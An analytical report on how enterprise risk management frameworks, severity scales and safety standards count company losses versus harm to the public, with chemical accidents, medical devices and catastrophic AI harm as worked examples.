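# Company Losses and Public Harm in Enterprise Risk Management, with Catastrophic AI Risk as the Test Case

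## How companies record risk, and whose losses they count

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide process for identifying, rating and responding to whatever could affect the company's objectives. It puts risks as different as currency swings, data breaches and factory fires on one list, so that directors can compare them and decide where to spend money. Banks also manage operational risk, which banking rules define as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. In both practices, managers mostly measure the organization's own losses, such as fines, write-downs, lost business and damage to its reputation. Many of the same events also hurt people outside the company. For developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the potential harm to others may far exceed any loss the developers could suffer themselves.

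### The routine

The best-known guidance on ERM comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, a US group of accounting, finance and audit associations. Its 2017 framework has five components and 20 principles, listed in the University of Montana's *COSO ERM Framework Overview*. Other guidance describes much the same work in different terms. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarizes the common practice in six steps.

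Managers first establish what the company wants to achieve, which rules it must follow, and what customers and regulators expect. They then list the events that could help or hinder those objectives. For each event, they estimate how likely it is and how large its impact would be, then multiply the two to get an exposure. They rank the events by exposure and choose a response to each. They keep monitoring the risks because both estimates go out of date.

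Companies list their risks in a risk register. In Quinn and colleagues' template, each row describes an event and gives its category, likelihood, impact and exposure, along with the planned response and its cost, a named owner and a status. The owner is responsible for keeping that risk within the company's limits.

Those limits start from risk appetite, the amount and type of risk a company is willing to accept in pursuit of its objectives. The most senior leaders set it, usually in general terms, and narrower statements of risk tolerance make it specific enough to apply. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its email to work for most of the day and so allows no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours. If a risk in the register exceeds the limits, the company has to spend money to reduce it, insure against it or stop the activity.

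Each unit keeps its own risk register. Staff higher up merge the registers, convert the ratings to a common scale and rank the risks to give the board a short profile of the largest ones. The detailed notes stay at lower levels in a separate record, so the register is only a summary. This is sensible, since no board could read every engineer's file, but it makes the board much more likely to see a risk's rating than the explanation for it.

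Business units own the risks their work creates, a separate risk function monitors and challenges how they handle those risks, and internal audit independently checks both. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Statements of Position* call this arrangement the Three Lines Model.

Practice is looser than this. AICPA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026) reports a survey of 331 senior executives and board-level leaders by the American Institute of CPAs and North Carolina State University. Only 30% called their organization's risk oversight mature or robust, and 29% had formally stated a risk appetite as part of strategic planning. Only 22% said their process explicitly gets leaders thinking about risks five to ten years away. In many organizations, then, executives discuss whether a risk fits the organization's appetite without a written limit to compare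 it with.

### Whose losses

An organization's objectives, not the six steps, determine whose losses belong in the impact column. The 2004 edition of *The Orange Book*, a UK government manual on managing risk in public bodies, states that a private organization's main purpose is generally to increase shareholder value, while a government department's is to deliver a service or an outcome in the public interest. Both can follow the same steps, but an outbreak of illness is itself a failure to meet the objective for a department that exists to keep people healthy, whereas a company with a financial objective records the outbreak in its register when it threatens revenue, costs or reputation.

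Even in government, risk management tends to focus on the organization doing it. The 2025 update of the UK government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk* defines a principal risk as one that can seriously affect the organization's performance or reputation, and it covers the state's duty to protect the public under a separate principle. Quinn and colleagues write for companies and public agencies, and say ERM has the same purpose in both, which is to safeguard the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation. Their definition of cybersecurity risk also includes harm to individuals, other organizations and the nation, so some of the narrowing to the enterprise's own losses happens as risks are reported up to the board.

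In this report, external harm is harm to anyone other than the company and its investors. Internalized loss is the part of an external harm that returns to the company as a cost, for example through damages, fines or lost sales. Second parties are those who deal with the company, such as customers, investors and employees, and third parties are those who have no dealings with it.

A second party's loss may or may not be external harm. When a faulty heater burns a customer, she is a second party and her burn is external harm. An investor is also a second party, but his loss on the shares is not external. Separating second from third parties is useful because second parties can put pressure on a company through their dealings with it. A customer who no longer trusts the company can buy elsewhere, and a lender can charge more, so the company notices quickly. Someone who merely lives near the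 factory has no such dealings. She can sue, complain to a regulator or talk to a newspaper, but if none of these works, her injury costs the company nothing.

### A chemical leak in the register

At a plant that stores ammonia near a residential district, a valve could fail and release a toxic cloud that injures the neighbors. The plant's entry might look like this, with invented figures.

| Register field | Entry |
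|---|---|
| Description | Valve failure releases ammonia beyond the site boundary |
| Likelihood | 1 in 100 per year |
| Impact | $12 million: fine $2 million, lawsuits $5 million, shutdown $4 million, bad press $1 million |
| Exposure | $120,000 per year |
| Possible response | Gas detectors and automatic shutoff, $150,000 per year |
| Owner | Plant manager |

Every figure in the impact row is a cost to the company that results from the injury. The row doesn't record how many people went to the hospital, how badly the gas damaged their lungs or how long they took to recover. These facts affect the entry only if they change a fine, a settlement, the length of the shutdown or the press coverage. Suppose the wind had carried the gas over twice as many homes, and the additional victims had won no compensation because they could not prove what they had breathed. The impact would still be $12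 million unless the regulator or the newspapers reacted more strongly.

The $12 million doesn't measure compensation either, because only the lawsuits pay the neighbors. The fine goes to the government, and customers who leave because of the bad press take their money to a competitor. Internalized loss can therefore give a company a reason to be careful without making the victims any better off. It can also exceed the harm to the public, since a frightening accident that hurts nobody may still lead to a long shutdown.

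Other losses have no obvious way of becoming costs to the company. Guignet, Jenkins and colleagues (2023), in *The External Costs of Industrial Chemical Accidents*, measured one such loss, in the value of nearby homes. They joined US plants' accident reports for 2004 to 2019 to nationwide records of home sales, and compared how prices changed after an accident for homes near the plant and homes farther away. Most accidents had no detectable effect. But after accidents that caused deaths, injuries or damage outside the plant, or that forced neighbors to evacuate or shelter indoors, homes within 5.75 kilometers lost 2 to 3% of their value, and the loss lasted at least 15 years.

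The average loss was $5,350 per home, or $39.5 billion in total around the 661 plants that had such accidents. The median loss per community was $24.9 million. House prices reflect what buyers will pay to live near the plant afterward, so they are a poor measure of the pain and medical bills of people the gas has already hurt. The estimate therefore covers only part of the external harm.

Counting lost home values is enough to change the decision in the example. On the plant's own figures, detectors that cost $150,000 a year would remove an exposure of at most $120,000 a year, so the manager has a reason to turn them down. With the same detectors and the same odds of a leak, adding the median loss in home values raises the impact to $36.9 million and the exposure to $369,000 a year, assuming the lawsuits cover injuries and not house prices. The detectors are then worth buying if they prevent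 most such leaks.

A real company would seldom base a decision on this arithmetic alone. Managers care about people who live nearby, insurers make demands, and some companies rate injuries and financial losses on separate severity scales. The Clean Air Act also requires US plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain chemicals to run a risk management program and file a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the duties include a worst-case release scenario and an accident history, and they increase with the threat to the community. A process qualifies for the lightest tier only if it has had no accident with offsite consequences in the previous five years and its worst-case release would not reach public places such as schools or hospitals.

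A plant can therefore have two documents about the same tank. The ERM register lists the tank as a source of fines, lawsuits and lost production, while the plan for the EPA focuses on the people inside a zone around it. About 12,000 facilities were in the EPA program in 2020, which is good evidence that ordinary companies can record a danger to their neighbors as harm to those neighbors rather than as a company loss. They do it because a statute requires them to. How much they must do is still in dispute. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cut back many of the requirements it had added in 2024, for an estimated saving of about $235 million to $242 million a year.

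Accidents have continued under the program. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), a submission by a group of former EPA staff who oppose the cuts, cites 335 reportable accidents with offsite impacts between 2014 and 2023, a count taken from the agency's own proposal. That is roughly 33 a year, and about 27% of all reportable accidents.

### From the leak to catastrophic AI harm

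Chemical leaks are a fairly easy case for ERM. Courts and regulators have long made plants pay for part of the damage they cause. US facilities in the EPA program reported an average of 202 accidents a year between 2004 and 2019, according to Guignet and colleagues, which gives managers a starting point for estimating likelihood. The typical damage to a community is serious, but a large manufacturer could pay for it.

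Catastrophic AI harm means harm from AI on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage, though each law or policy sets its own threshold. There is no comparable record of past cases, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a specific entity, such as a person or a company. If a terrorist used an AI system to develop a bioweapon, society at large would bear the harm. The commentary still recommends ERM to AI developers, chiefly for its breadth and its separate internal and external audits. For harm to society, it suggests environmental risk assessment, which weighs damage to health, ecosystems and the economy together. Using each method for a different purpose is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the results of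 the environmental assessment would reach the risk register that the board sees.

This raises two questions. The first is whether companies using these frameworks in practice give external harm any weight beyond the loss it causes the company. The second is whether a company could in principle enter a catastrophic AI harm in such a framework at its full size, with a severity rating, a likelihood, a limit and an owner, when most of the harm would fall on third parties. The answers can differ, because a company might be able to record such a harm and never do so, or might try in good faith and find that its severity scale goes no higher than the loss of the company.

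The framework texts and the design of severity scales show what companies are advised to count in practice, and company filings show which risks they describe to investors. Some reporting and due diligence laws also require companies to record their effects on other people, regardless of the financial effect on the business. Economic theory, stock market studies and accident records bear on practice less directly, by indicating how much of a public harm comes back to the company and therefore how poorly its own losses represent everyone else's. The evidence on what companies could record in principle is newer. It consists of AI management standards, the safety frameworks that AI developers publish and attempts to quantify catastrophic harm. These standards and policies can show what a company is able to record. Evidence of what companies do with those entries comes from budgets, accidents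 and court cases, and hardly any exists for catastrophic AI harm.

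## What the main framework texts count as a risk

A risk register lists only what the company counts as a risk, and many companies take their definition from a published framework. COSO and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) both define risk by its effect on the organization's objectives. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines operational risk by the losses a bank could suffer. A company can record harm to the public under any of these definitions, but its reason for recording the harm and the size of the risk it records depend on which definition it uses.

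### COSO's two frameworks

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) counts any possible event that would "adversely affect the achievement of objectives" as a risk. It sorts objectives into four categories: high-level goals that support the organization's mission (strategic), efficient use of its resources (operations), reliable reporting, and compliance with the law.

None of the categories is about people outside the organization, though compliance can involve their safety. COSO gives the example of a company that responds to health and safety regulations by setting an objective to package and label all chemicals as the rules require. The company meets that objective if it packages and labels the chemicals correctly, even if one of them later poisons someone.

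COSO's other examples show more clearly how it expected companies to use the definition. A drug company maintains extensive product safety protocols "to protect its brand." A company with its own delivery vehicles faces vehicle damage and "personal injury costs." It can train its drivers better, outsource the deliveries, buy insurance or accept the risk. For the company, these are alternatives to compare on price, but they affect pedestrians differently. Better driver training makes pedestrians safer, while insurance only makes it more likely that someone can pay them if they are hit. Outsourcing may leave them in the same danger from another company's vans.

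The 2004 text includes measures of risk other than money. For example, it describes a manufacturer that judges equipment failures by several criteria, including employee safety, repair time and cost.

COSO revised the framework in 2017 to tie risk more closely to strategy. It redefined risk as the possibility that events will "affect the achievement of strategy and business objectives," which covers good effects as well as bad ones. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) also warns boards about a strategy that meets its own goals but conflicts with the organization's mission, vision or core values.

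Public harm can also count as a risk when it conflicts with a company's mission. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), guidance by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), describes a pharmaceutical company considering a sharp rise in the price of drugs its competitors no longer sell. If the company's mission is to provide affordable health care, the plan is a risk even if it makes money. For a company without such a mission, the plan would be a risk only if it was likely to provoke customers, regulators or the press.

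### Whether "objectives" is a neutral word

ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (ISO, 2018). The definition does not mention money or shareholders. An earlier ISO vocabulary, quoted in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, gives "financial, health and safety, and environmental goals" as examples of what objectives can cover. The 2018 wording, which appears in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, drops the examples but still allows for different kinds of objectives. ISO 31000 also counts anyone affected by a decision as a stakeholder and advises organizations to consider stakeholders' views when setting criteria for judging risk.

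These frameworks therefore allow a company to count harm to the public as a risk in itself. A chemical company could adopt the objective that its plants injure none of their neighbors. A leak that hurts three people would then be a risk because of the injuries, whatever the lawsuits cost. This approach would be consistent with ISO 31000 and with COSO, which wrote in 2004 that effective ERM "does not dictate which objectives management should choose." Some organizations do this. COSO and WBCSD cite the Gold Coast Waterways Authority, an Australian public body whose risk appetite statement sets a low appetite for activities that endanger people using the waterways.

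But because the frameworks are neutral about objectives, a company with purely financial objectives follows them just as well. Whether harm to the neighbors counts as a risk then depends on who sets the objectives. According to COSO, managers choose them and the board oversees the choice. COSO says outside parties such as customers, suppliers and regulators may provide useful information but are not part of the company's risk management. Its examples of outside parties do not include people who live near the plant.

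People outside management can still impose an objective on a company. Legislators can pass a safety law, a large customer can require the objective in a contract, and founders can write a public-benefit duty into the charter, as the founders of some AI developers have. Even then, managers usually decide how to word the objective and how much to give up for it.

The objectives "comply with safety law" and "injure nobody" lead to the same register entries only if the law covers every serious danger, which is doubtful when the technology is new. If the company chooses the stricter wording and aims for zero deaths, an accident that kills one person and an accident that kills a thousand both miss the target. Unless the company also records how far it could miss, for instance by counting deaths, the cost to the business may be the only thing in the register that separates the two accidents.

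Objectives also compete with each other. COSO accepts that they have "differing degrees of importance and priority" and leaves managers to weigh them. If an AI developer made preventing mass deaths an objective, catastrophic harm would belong in its risk register. The developer would still have to decide how long to delay a profitable product for the sake of that objective, and neither COSO nor ISO specifies how much weight to give each.

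### How the 2018 guidance brings public matters in

In their 2018 guidance, COSO and WBCSD address harm to society or the environment under the heading of environmental, social and governance (ESG) risk. They begin by cautioning that "not all ESG issues present an enterprise-level risk." Managers have to translate each issue into an effect on the company's strategy and objectives before entering it in the risk register. Water scarcity, for example, becomes the possibility that drought will reduce a company's crop yields and revenue.

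The sample criteria for rating impact follow the same approach. An event is catastrophic if it causes a large enough fall in earnings or share price, more than six months of bad international press with lost revenue, heavy staff turnover, large legal costs or the loss of important customers. The table does not list deaths. COSO and WBCSD say that costs and benefits to the company "should be the primary focus," and that costs to society are worth adding because they can affect the company's long-term value. Their example is the airline JetBlue, which studied the health of Caribbean beaches and mangroves because tourists buy tickets to see them, and found that cleaner shorelines and water were associated with higher revenue per seat.

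In another of their cases, a technology company used the method to estimate how bad a battery safety failure would be. A 2006 recall of 4.1 million laptop batteries had cost $400 million, or about $98 per battery. The company had sold 5 million batteries, so it estimated its own exposure at $490 million, and it hired three people to tighten its safety controls.

The estimate includes nothing for burns or house fires. Customers still benefited, perhaps sooner than if the managers had first tried to agree on the price of a burn. Translating the danger to customers into the cost of a recall worked because both were reasons to take the same action. It would have worked badly for a hazard that no regulator could trace to the company, because there would have been no recall to price.

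The guidance isn't entirely consistent, and some of it counts harm to people apart from its effect on the company. COSO and WBCSD suggest that companies may want a definition of value that includes value to society. They note that some organizations rate any risk of a significant safety incident as high, whether or not it can be expressed in money. They also make an exception for human rights, where the company is supposed to judge severity from the position of the people it may harm. Under this approach, serious harm to an indigenous group would rate as severe even if the group had little chance of organizing a successful protest and so might pose almost no risk to the company.

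This evidence covers what COSO recommends and permits, but not what companies write in their risk registers, which they seldom publish. A company can quote ISO 31000 in its annual report and never list a danger to the public, and a company with no framework can take great care to avoid harming its neighbors. The 2018 guidance has a little evidence on practice, from surveys of about 70 risk and sustainability professionals at two meetings in 2017. More than 65% of the risk professionals said their company used no scientific method to quantify sustainability issues, and another 23% didn't know whether it did. COSO and WBCSD also found that the issues in companies' sustainability reports did not always match the risks in their risk disclosures. The surveys are small and old, but they suggest that even this company-centered guidance went beyond what most of these companies were doing.

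### The Basel definition and recorded losses

The argument about neutral objectives doesn't apply to operational risk in banks, because the definition doesn't mention objectives. The Bank for International Settlements, which publishes the Basel Committee's standards, defines operational risk as a "risk of loss," and the loss is the bank's. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* describes legal risk as including exposure to fines, penalties, punitive damages and private settlements.

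The committee sorts losses into seven types of event:

- internal fraud
- external fraud
- employment practices and workplace safety
- clients, products and business practices
- damage to physical assets
- business disruption and system failures
- execution, delivery and process management

Several of these categories involve harm to other people. If a customer slips on a wet floor in a branch, her injury claim belongs under workplace safety, and if a bank sells savers an unsuitable product, their claims belong under clients and products. In both cases the bank records its own loss.

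These records can then affect how much capital the bank must hold, meaning funds from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the requirement is one figure based on the size of the bank's business, B, multiplied by another that reflects its past losses. With L as the average annual loss over the past ten years, the multiplier is:

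ln(e − 1 + (15L / B)^0.8)

A bank with B of €1 billion and average losses of €100 million a year has a multiplier of about 1.13, so it needs about €1.13 billion of capital for operational risk. If it mis-sells a product and costs its customers €500 million, and a court makes it repay them in full, its average loss rises by €50 million a year and the requirement rises to about €1.29 billion. If the customers have missed the deadline to sue, the requirement stays at €1.13 billion, even though they don't get their money back.

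Supervisors may also fix the multiplier at one, as the European Union has done, and past losses then make no difference to the requirement.

The Basel definition of operational risk also excludes reputational risk. When customers leave a bank after a scandal, the lost business is an internalized loss but not an operational risk loss. In the ammonia example, the entry would leave out the $1 million for bad press.

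The definition is narrow for sound reasons. The committee wants to know how much capital a bank needs to survive its own losses, and a bank that survives protects its depositors. Supervisors review reputational risk separately, and other rules, including capital surcharges for the most systemically important banks, address the danger a failing bank poses to everyone else. The definition is misleading only when someone uses it to judge how much harm an organization could do, especially catastrophic AI harm, for which there are no past losses to record.

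### Safety standards

Engineers who design dangerous products use a different definition of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote for committees that draft safety standards, defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people," or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of that harm. ISO 14971 (2019), the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same definitions. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), takes a similar approach. It defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment.

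Under these definitions, an injury counts even if the manufacturer has not adopted safety as an objective and will not have to pay. Suppose a software fault could make a hospital infusion pump deliver a painkiller too fast and kill a patient. The manufacturer expects such a death to cost it $30 million for a recall, $9 million in settlements and $20 million in lost sales. The table uses these invented figures to show how the manufacturer might record the fault under each text.

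| Text | Consequence entered |
|---|---|
| COSO, with financial objectives | Loss of $59 million |
| ISO 31000, with patient safety as an objective | Death of a patient, with the $59 million as a separate effect on financial objectives |
| Basel method, if it applied to manufacturers | Loss of $39 million once the company books it, without the lost sales |
| ISO 14971 | Death of a patient |
| MIL-STD-882E, for a pump in a military hospital | Death, which belongs in the highest severity category |

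The difference affects how the manufacturer can respond. Insurance is a normal response to risk under COSO, and insurance against patients' claims could reduce the loss in the COSO entry by up to $9 million. It would not change the ISO 14971 entry, because the manufacturer can lower that rating only by making the death less likely or the injury less severe. Under that standard, manufacturers are to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then provide safety information and, where appropriate, training. A false rumor that frightens hospitals away from a safe pump is a serious matter under COSO but doesn't count as a risk under ISO 14971.

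Safety standards still leave companies a lot of discretion. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although regulators can inspect them. If a risk fails the criteria and further controls aren't practicable, the manufacturer may accept it when the device's medical benefits outweigh it, but profit doesn't count as a benefit. The manufacturer therefore has a say in how much risk to patients is acceptable, but it has to count a patient's death as a harm.

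The definition of harm clearly covers mass deaths from an AI system, but it fits economic damage poorly unless property is destroyed, and it does not obviously cover lost jobs or a manipulated election. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard written for AI, covers more of these effects on society.

ISO 14971 expressly excludes business risk management from its scope, so a device maker that practices ERM keeps two sets of risk records for the same pump, much as a chemical plant does for a tank. The engineers' file lists the patient's death as a possible harm. The board reads the enterprise register, where the pump may appear as a $59 million item ranked below a currency risk, unless the company's severity scale covers deaths as well as dollars.

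## Severity scales and risk appetite set by company finances

A severity scale divides possible consequences into ordered bands so that managers can rate a factory fire and a lawsuit on the same terms. A company can build its scale to cover deaths as well as financial losses. Most scales have a financial column, with bands usually based on the company's own accounts.

### Building the scale

In *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a Deloitte guide that COSO commissioned, Curtis and Carey (2012) give a sample scale with five ratings, from incidental to extreme. They leave the dollar amounts blank because each company needs its own. They note that companies typically measure financial impact by gains and losses, earnings, or capital.

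A hypothetical company earns $500 million a year and has $2 billion of equity, which is what shareholders would have left after the company paid its debts. Its finance staff might first set the top severity band, starting at the smallest loss that would put the company's survival in doubt. If lenders could demand early repayment once a loss wiped out half the equity, that band would start at $1 billion. The staff could then set the lower bands as percentages of annual earnings.

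| Rating | Loss to the company | Where the band starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over $1 billion | Half of equity |
| 4 | $125 million to $1 billion | 25% of annual earnings |
| 3 | $25 million to $125 million | 5% of annual earnings |
| 2 | $5 million to $25 million | 1% of annual earnings |
| 1 | Up to $5 million | Zero |

A company one-tenth the size, using the same percentages, would start its top band at $100 million. If a gas leak cost either company $110 million, the smaller one would rate it 5 and the larger one 3, even if the leak put the same number of neighbors in the hospital. The ratings correctly show which company might go bankrupt, but they show very little about how bad the leak was.

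The company also needs a likelihood scale. Curtis and Carey's sample runs from "frequent," at least once every two years, to "rare," once in 100 years or less. Together, the two sample scales form a risk matrix with 25 cells. Managers put each risk in a cell, and each cell has an overall level such as low, medium, high or very high.

Risk appetite determines the boundaries between levels. A company willing to take more risk moves them toward the corner where both ratings are highest, so fewer risks count as very high. A cautious company moves them the other way. In Curtis and Carey's example, a company identifies 60 risks and reports the 12 in the very high region to its executives and board. A small shift in the boundary could therefore determine whether directors hear about a risk.

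Many organizations also multiply the two ratings to get a score. Curtis and Carey warn that the ratings are only labels and don't suit arithmetic. In the table above, a 4 starts at 25 times the loss of a 2, even though the rating is only twice as high.

### Scales that organizations have published

Companies seldom publish their risk matrices, but some public and nonprofit bodies do. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* has three severity levels, and the highest starts at an annual loss of $10 million. Separate rows cover disruption, reputation, and health and safety. *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*, from Fleming College in Canada, has five levels, and the highest starts at $3.5 million. Its "People" column lists the loss of several key leaders or multiple critical staff as severe, which would mainly harm the college.

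Curtis and Carey's sample scale gives its top rating, 5, to a large financial loss, long-term bad press abroad, serious prosecution, the departure of several senior leaders, or "significant injuries or fatalities" to employees or to others such as customers and vendors. The company rates a risk by its worst consequence, so a death rates a 5 even if it costs the company nothing. The sample criteria that COSO and WBCSD published six years later are worse in this respect because they don't list deaths. But the outsiders Curtis and Carey give as examples all do business with the company, and neighbors aren't mentioned.

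Severity scales in more dangerous industries often have separate columns for different kinds of harm. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, lists the usual four as people, environment, assets and reputation. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard puts a death, irreversible and significant environmental damage, and a loss of $10 million or more in the same top category.

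### Two events with the same score

Suppose the invented company faces two possible events, each of which would cost it just over $1 billion. In event A, a fire destroys an uninsured factory and injures nobody. In event B, a contaminated product kills 100,000 people. The cost of event B could be this low because many families might be unable to prove what caused the deaths, and a company can't pay out more than it owns.

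Both events get a 5, the highest rating. If they are equally likely, they belong in the same cell and rank equally. Adding a band for losses over $10 billion wouldn't separate them, because event B costs the company no more than event A.

More precise dollar estimates wouldn't help either. If each event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, each has an exposure of about $1 million a year. A safeguard that prevented event B for $2 million a year would, like the gas detectors at the ammonia plant, cost the company more than it saved. It would also save an average of 100 lives a year, at $20,000 per life.

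Adding a deaths column, with one to nine deaths rated 4 and ten or more rated 5, would greatly improve how the company rates most industrial accidents. An accident that killed 20 people and cost the company $30 million would move from a 3 to a 5, and the board would be more likely to see it. Event B would also keep its 5 even if the company avoided paying the families anything.

Events A and B still tie, though, and event B now also ties with an accident that kills ten people. The company could add four more ratings, each starting at ten times as many deaths as the one before, so that 100,000 deaths would rate a 9. It would then have to decide what financial loss, if any, would also rate a 9. Losing all $2 billion of its equity would wipe out the shareholders, and the company has little more to lose. If it leaves the financial column blank above 5, it accepts that no financial loss of its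 own can be as serious as 100 deaths. A board might agree with that in principle but still object to the resulting budget.

Putting deaths and dollars in the same row also implies an exchange rate between them. In the five-level version, ten deaths rank with a loss of $1 billion, or $100 million per death. The Department of Defense's top category begins at one death or $10 million. The invented company's top band has no upper limit, so 100,000 deaths also rank with a $1 billion loss. Nobody chose or would defend the resulting rate of $10,000 per death.

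When two risks rated 5 compete for the same budget, reading across a row of the severity scale can mean trading lives for money. Until then, a manager could fairly say that the columns only sort risks. Wolters Kluwer similarly notes that when one event scores high for people and another scores high for the environment, the ratings alone can't show which is worse. California's regulator requires large energy utilities to put an explicit dollar value on safety, which at least gives outsiders a number to dispute.

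The deaths column also doesn't specify what probability of death is unacceptable. A board could decide that a one in 200 chance each year of killing ten people requires new safeguards, or it could accept the risk. Curtis and Carey suggest that within a group of very high risks, a company may put extreme safety risks ahead of extreme financial ones, but they leave the choice to the company. The people who might die have no part in the decision and usually can't find out what the board chose.

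### The case against risk matrices

Risk matrices have faults even when a company's own losses are all that matter. Cox (2008) examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, and can even give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

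Eight to Late (2009), a blog on project management, uses a four-cell grid to show how a risk matrix can give a higher rating to the risk with the smaller expected loss. Suppose a company divides likelihood into low and high at 50% a year, and losses at $50 million. A 40% chance of losing $40 million is low on both scales, so its overall rating is low. A 60% chance of losing $10 million is high on likelihood and low on loss, so its rating is medium. But the expected losses are $16 million for the low-rated risk and $6 million for the medium-rated one.

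Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common. Accidents often follow this pattern, since plants have many small leaks and very few disasters. The problem also arises outside toy examples. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a case from Cox's work in which an earlier version of the Department of Defense's matrix puts two fuel leak hazards in the wrong order.

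Oil companies rely heavily on risk matrices, and some of the sharpest criticism of them comes from petroleum engineers. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis at the University of Stavanger, reviewed 30 Society of Petroleum Engineers papers and several standards to assess whether matrices lead to better decisions. In a later paper, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found more than 100 papers documenting the use of matrices and described several flaws that earlier critics had missed. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarizes their work.

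According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold told an industry audience that matrices produce arbitrary decisions and that it is "scary that they are considered best practices." At the invented company, for example, if the finance staff had started band 4 at $100 million instead of $125 million, the $110 million gas leak would have rated a 4, with no change in the plant or the danger.

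Some engineers in Bratvold's audience answered that matrices are good for communication, whatever their flaws. Bratvold replied that risk management is too important for simplicity to be the goal. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices on similar grounds, saying they keep a workshop on track and start arguments that can be more useful than the rating itself. He also objects that Cox tested badly designed matrices, that hardly anyone uses a grid of four cells, and that a company with hundreds of risks should merge them into 20 or 30 before worrying about ties. Talbot points out that Cox himself concluded that matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments."

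Talbot is right that a mathematical test can't measure the value of a good discussion. But he defends the matrix more from experience than from evidence that companies make better decisions with one than without one, and Cox noted in 2008 that there was little rigorous research on this. People also tend to rate the same hazard differently, and a better grid can reduce that disagreement only if it defines the bands clearly.

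His advice does not solve the problem with events A and B. Merging risks shortens the list, but event B would still share a rating with events that kill nobody. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that ranking by category can hide important differences when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Catastrophic AI harm would be an extreme case of such a difference in size.

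### Public limits on the risk of death

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, uses risk limits that don't depend on a company's finances. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Some are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and others are so small that they are broadly acceptable. Between the two, a risk is tolerable if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, a company must reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost."

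| Risk | HSE guideline, per year |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker or member of the public: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of a worker: unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more: intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE treats these numbers as guidelines and says the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite," because most British industries keep risks well below them and public concern often matters more. It is stricter about new housing near chemical plants, and generally advises against a significant development if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Cost affects public limits too, since refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an old plant safer.

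Limits on individual risk are not enough for a catastrophe. Suppose event B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill about 100,000 people in a country of 70 million. If everyone were equally exposed, each person's risk of dying in it would be about 1.4 in a million a year, just above the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

For this reason HSE also looks at how many people a single accident could kill. It uses FN-curves, graphs that show the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit across the graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. HSE's published limit is a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for other accidents is:

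F = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)

For 100,000 deaths, that gives 1 in 10 million a year, so event B would be 10,000 times too frequent. A regulator more averse to large disasters might make the permitted frequency fall with the square of the number of deaths, which would lower the limit to 1 in 20 billion a year. Neither figure is an official limit. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit dam failures or crowd crushes, let alone a new technology. But any such limit would separate event B from event A, which kills nobody and so wouldn't appear on the graph.

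The graph also requires a finer likelihood scale than many companies use. On Curtis and Carey's sample scale, accidents that happen once in 200 years and once in 20,000 years are both rated "rare." A company that recorded only that rating couldn't tell whether it met HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. For a new hazard, the company might have no reliable way to estimate the frequency. The same problem makes it hard to set thresholds for AI risk.

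HSE based its limit for large accidents on a political decision about Canvey Island, a community on the Thames next to several oil and gas installations. Parliament discussed reports on how many residents an accident there might kill. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. An official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

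HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society as a whole is willing to live with it for the sake of the benefits, even if not everyone would agree to have it imposed on them. On Canvey Island, ministers accepted the risk on the residents' behalf. The residents could vote against those ministers, though voters elsewhere, who shared the benefits but not the danger, greatly outnumbered them. People who live near a company's plants have even less influence over the risk appetite its board sets.

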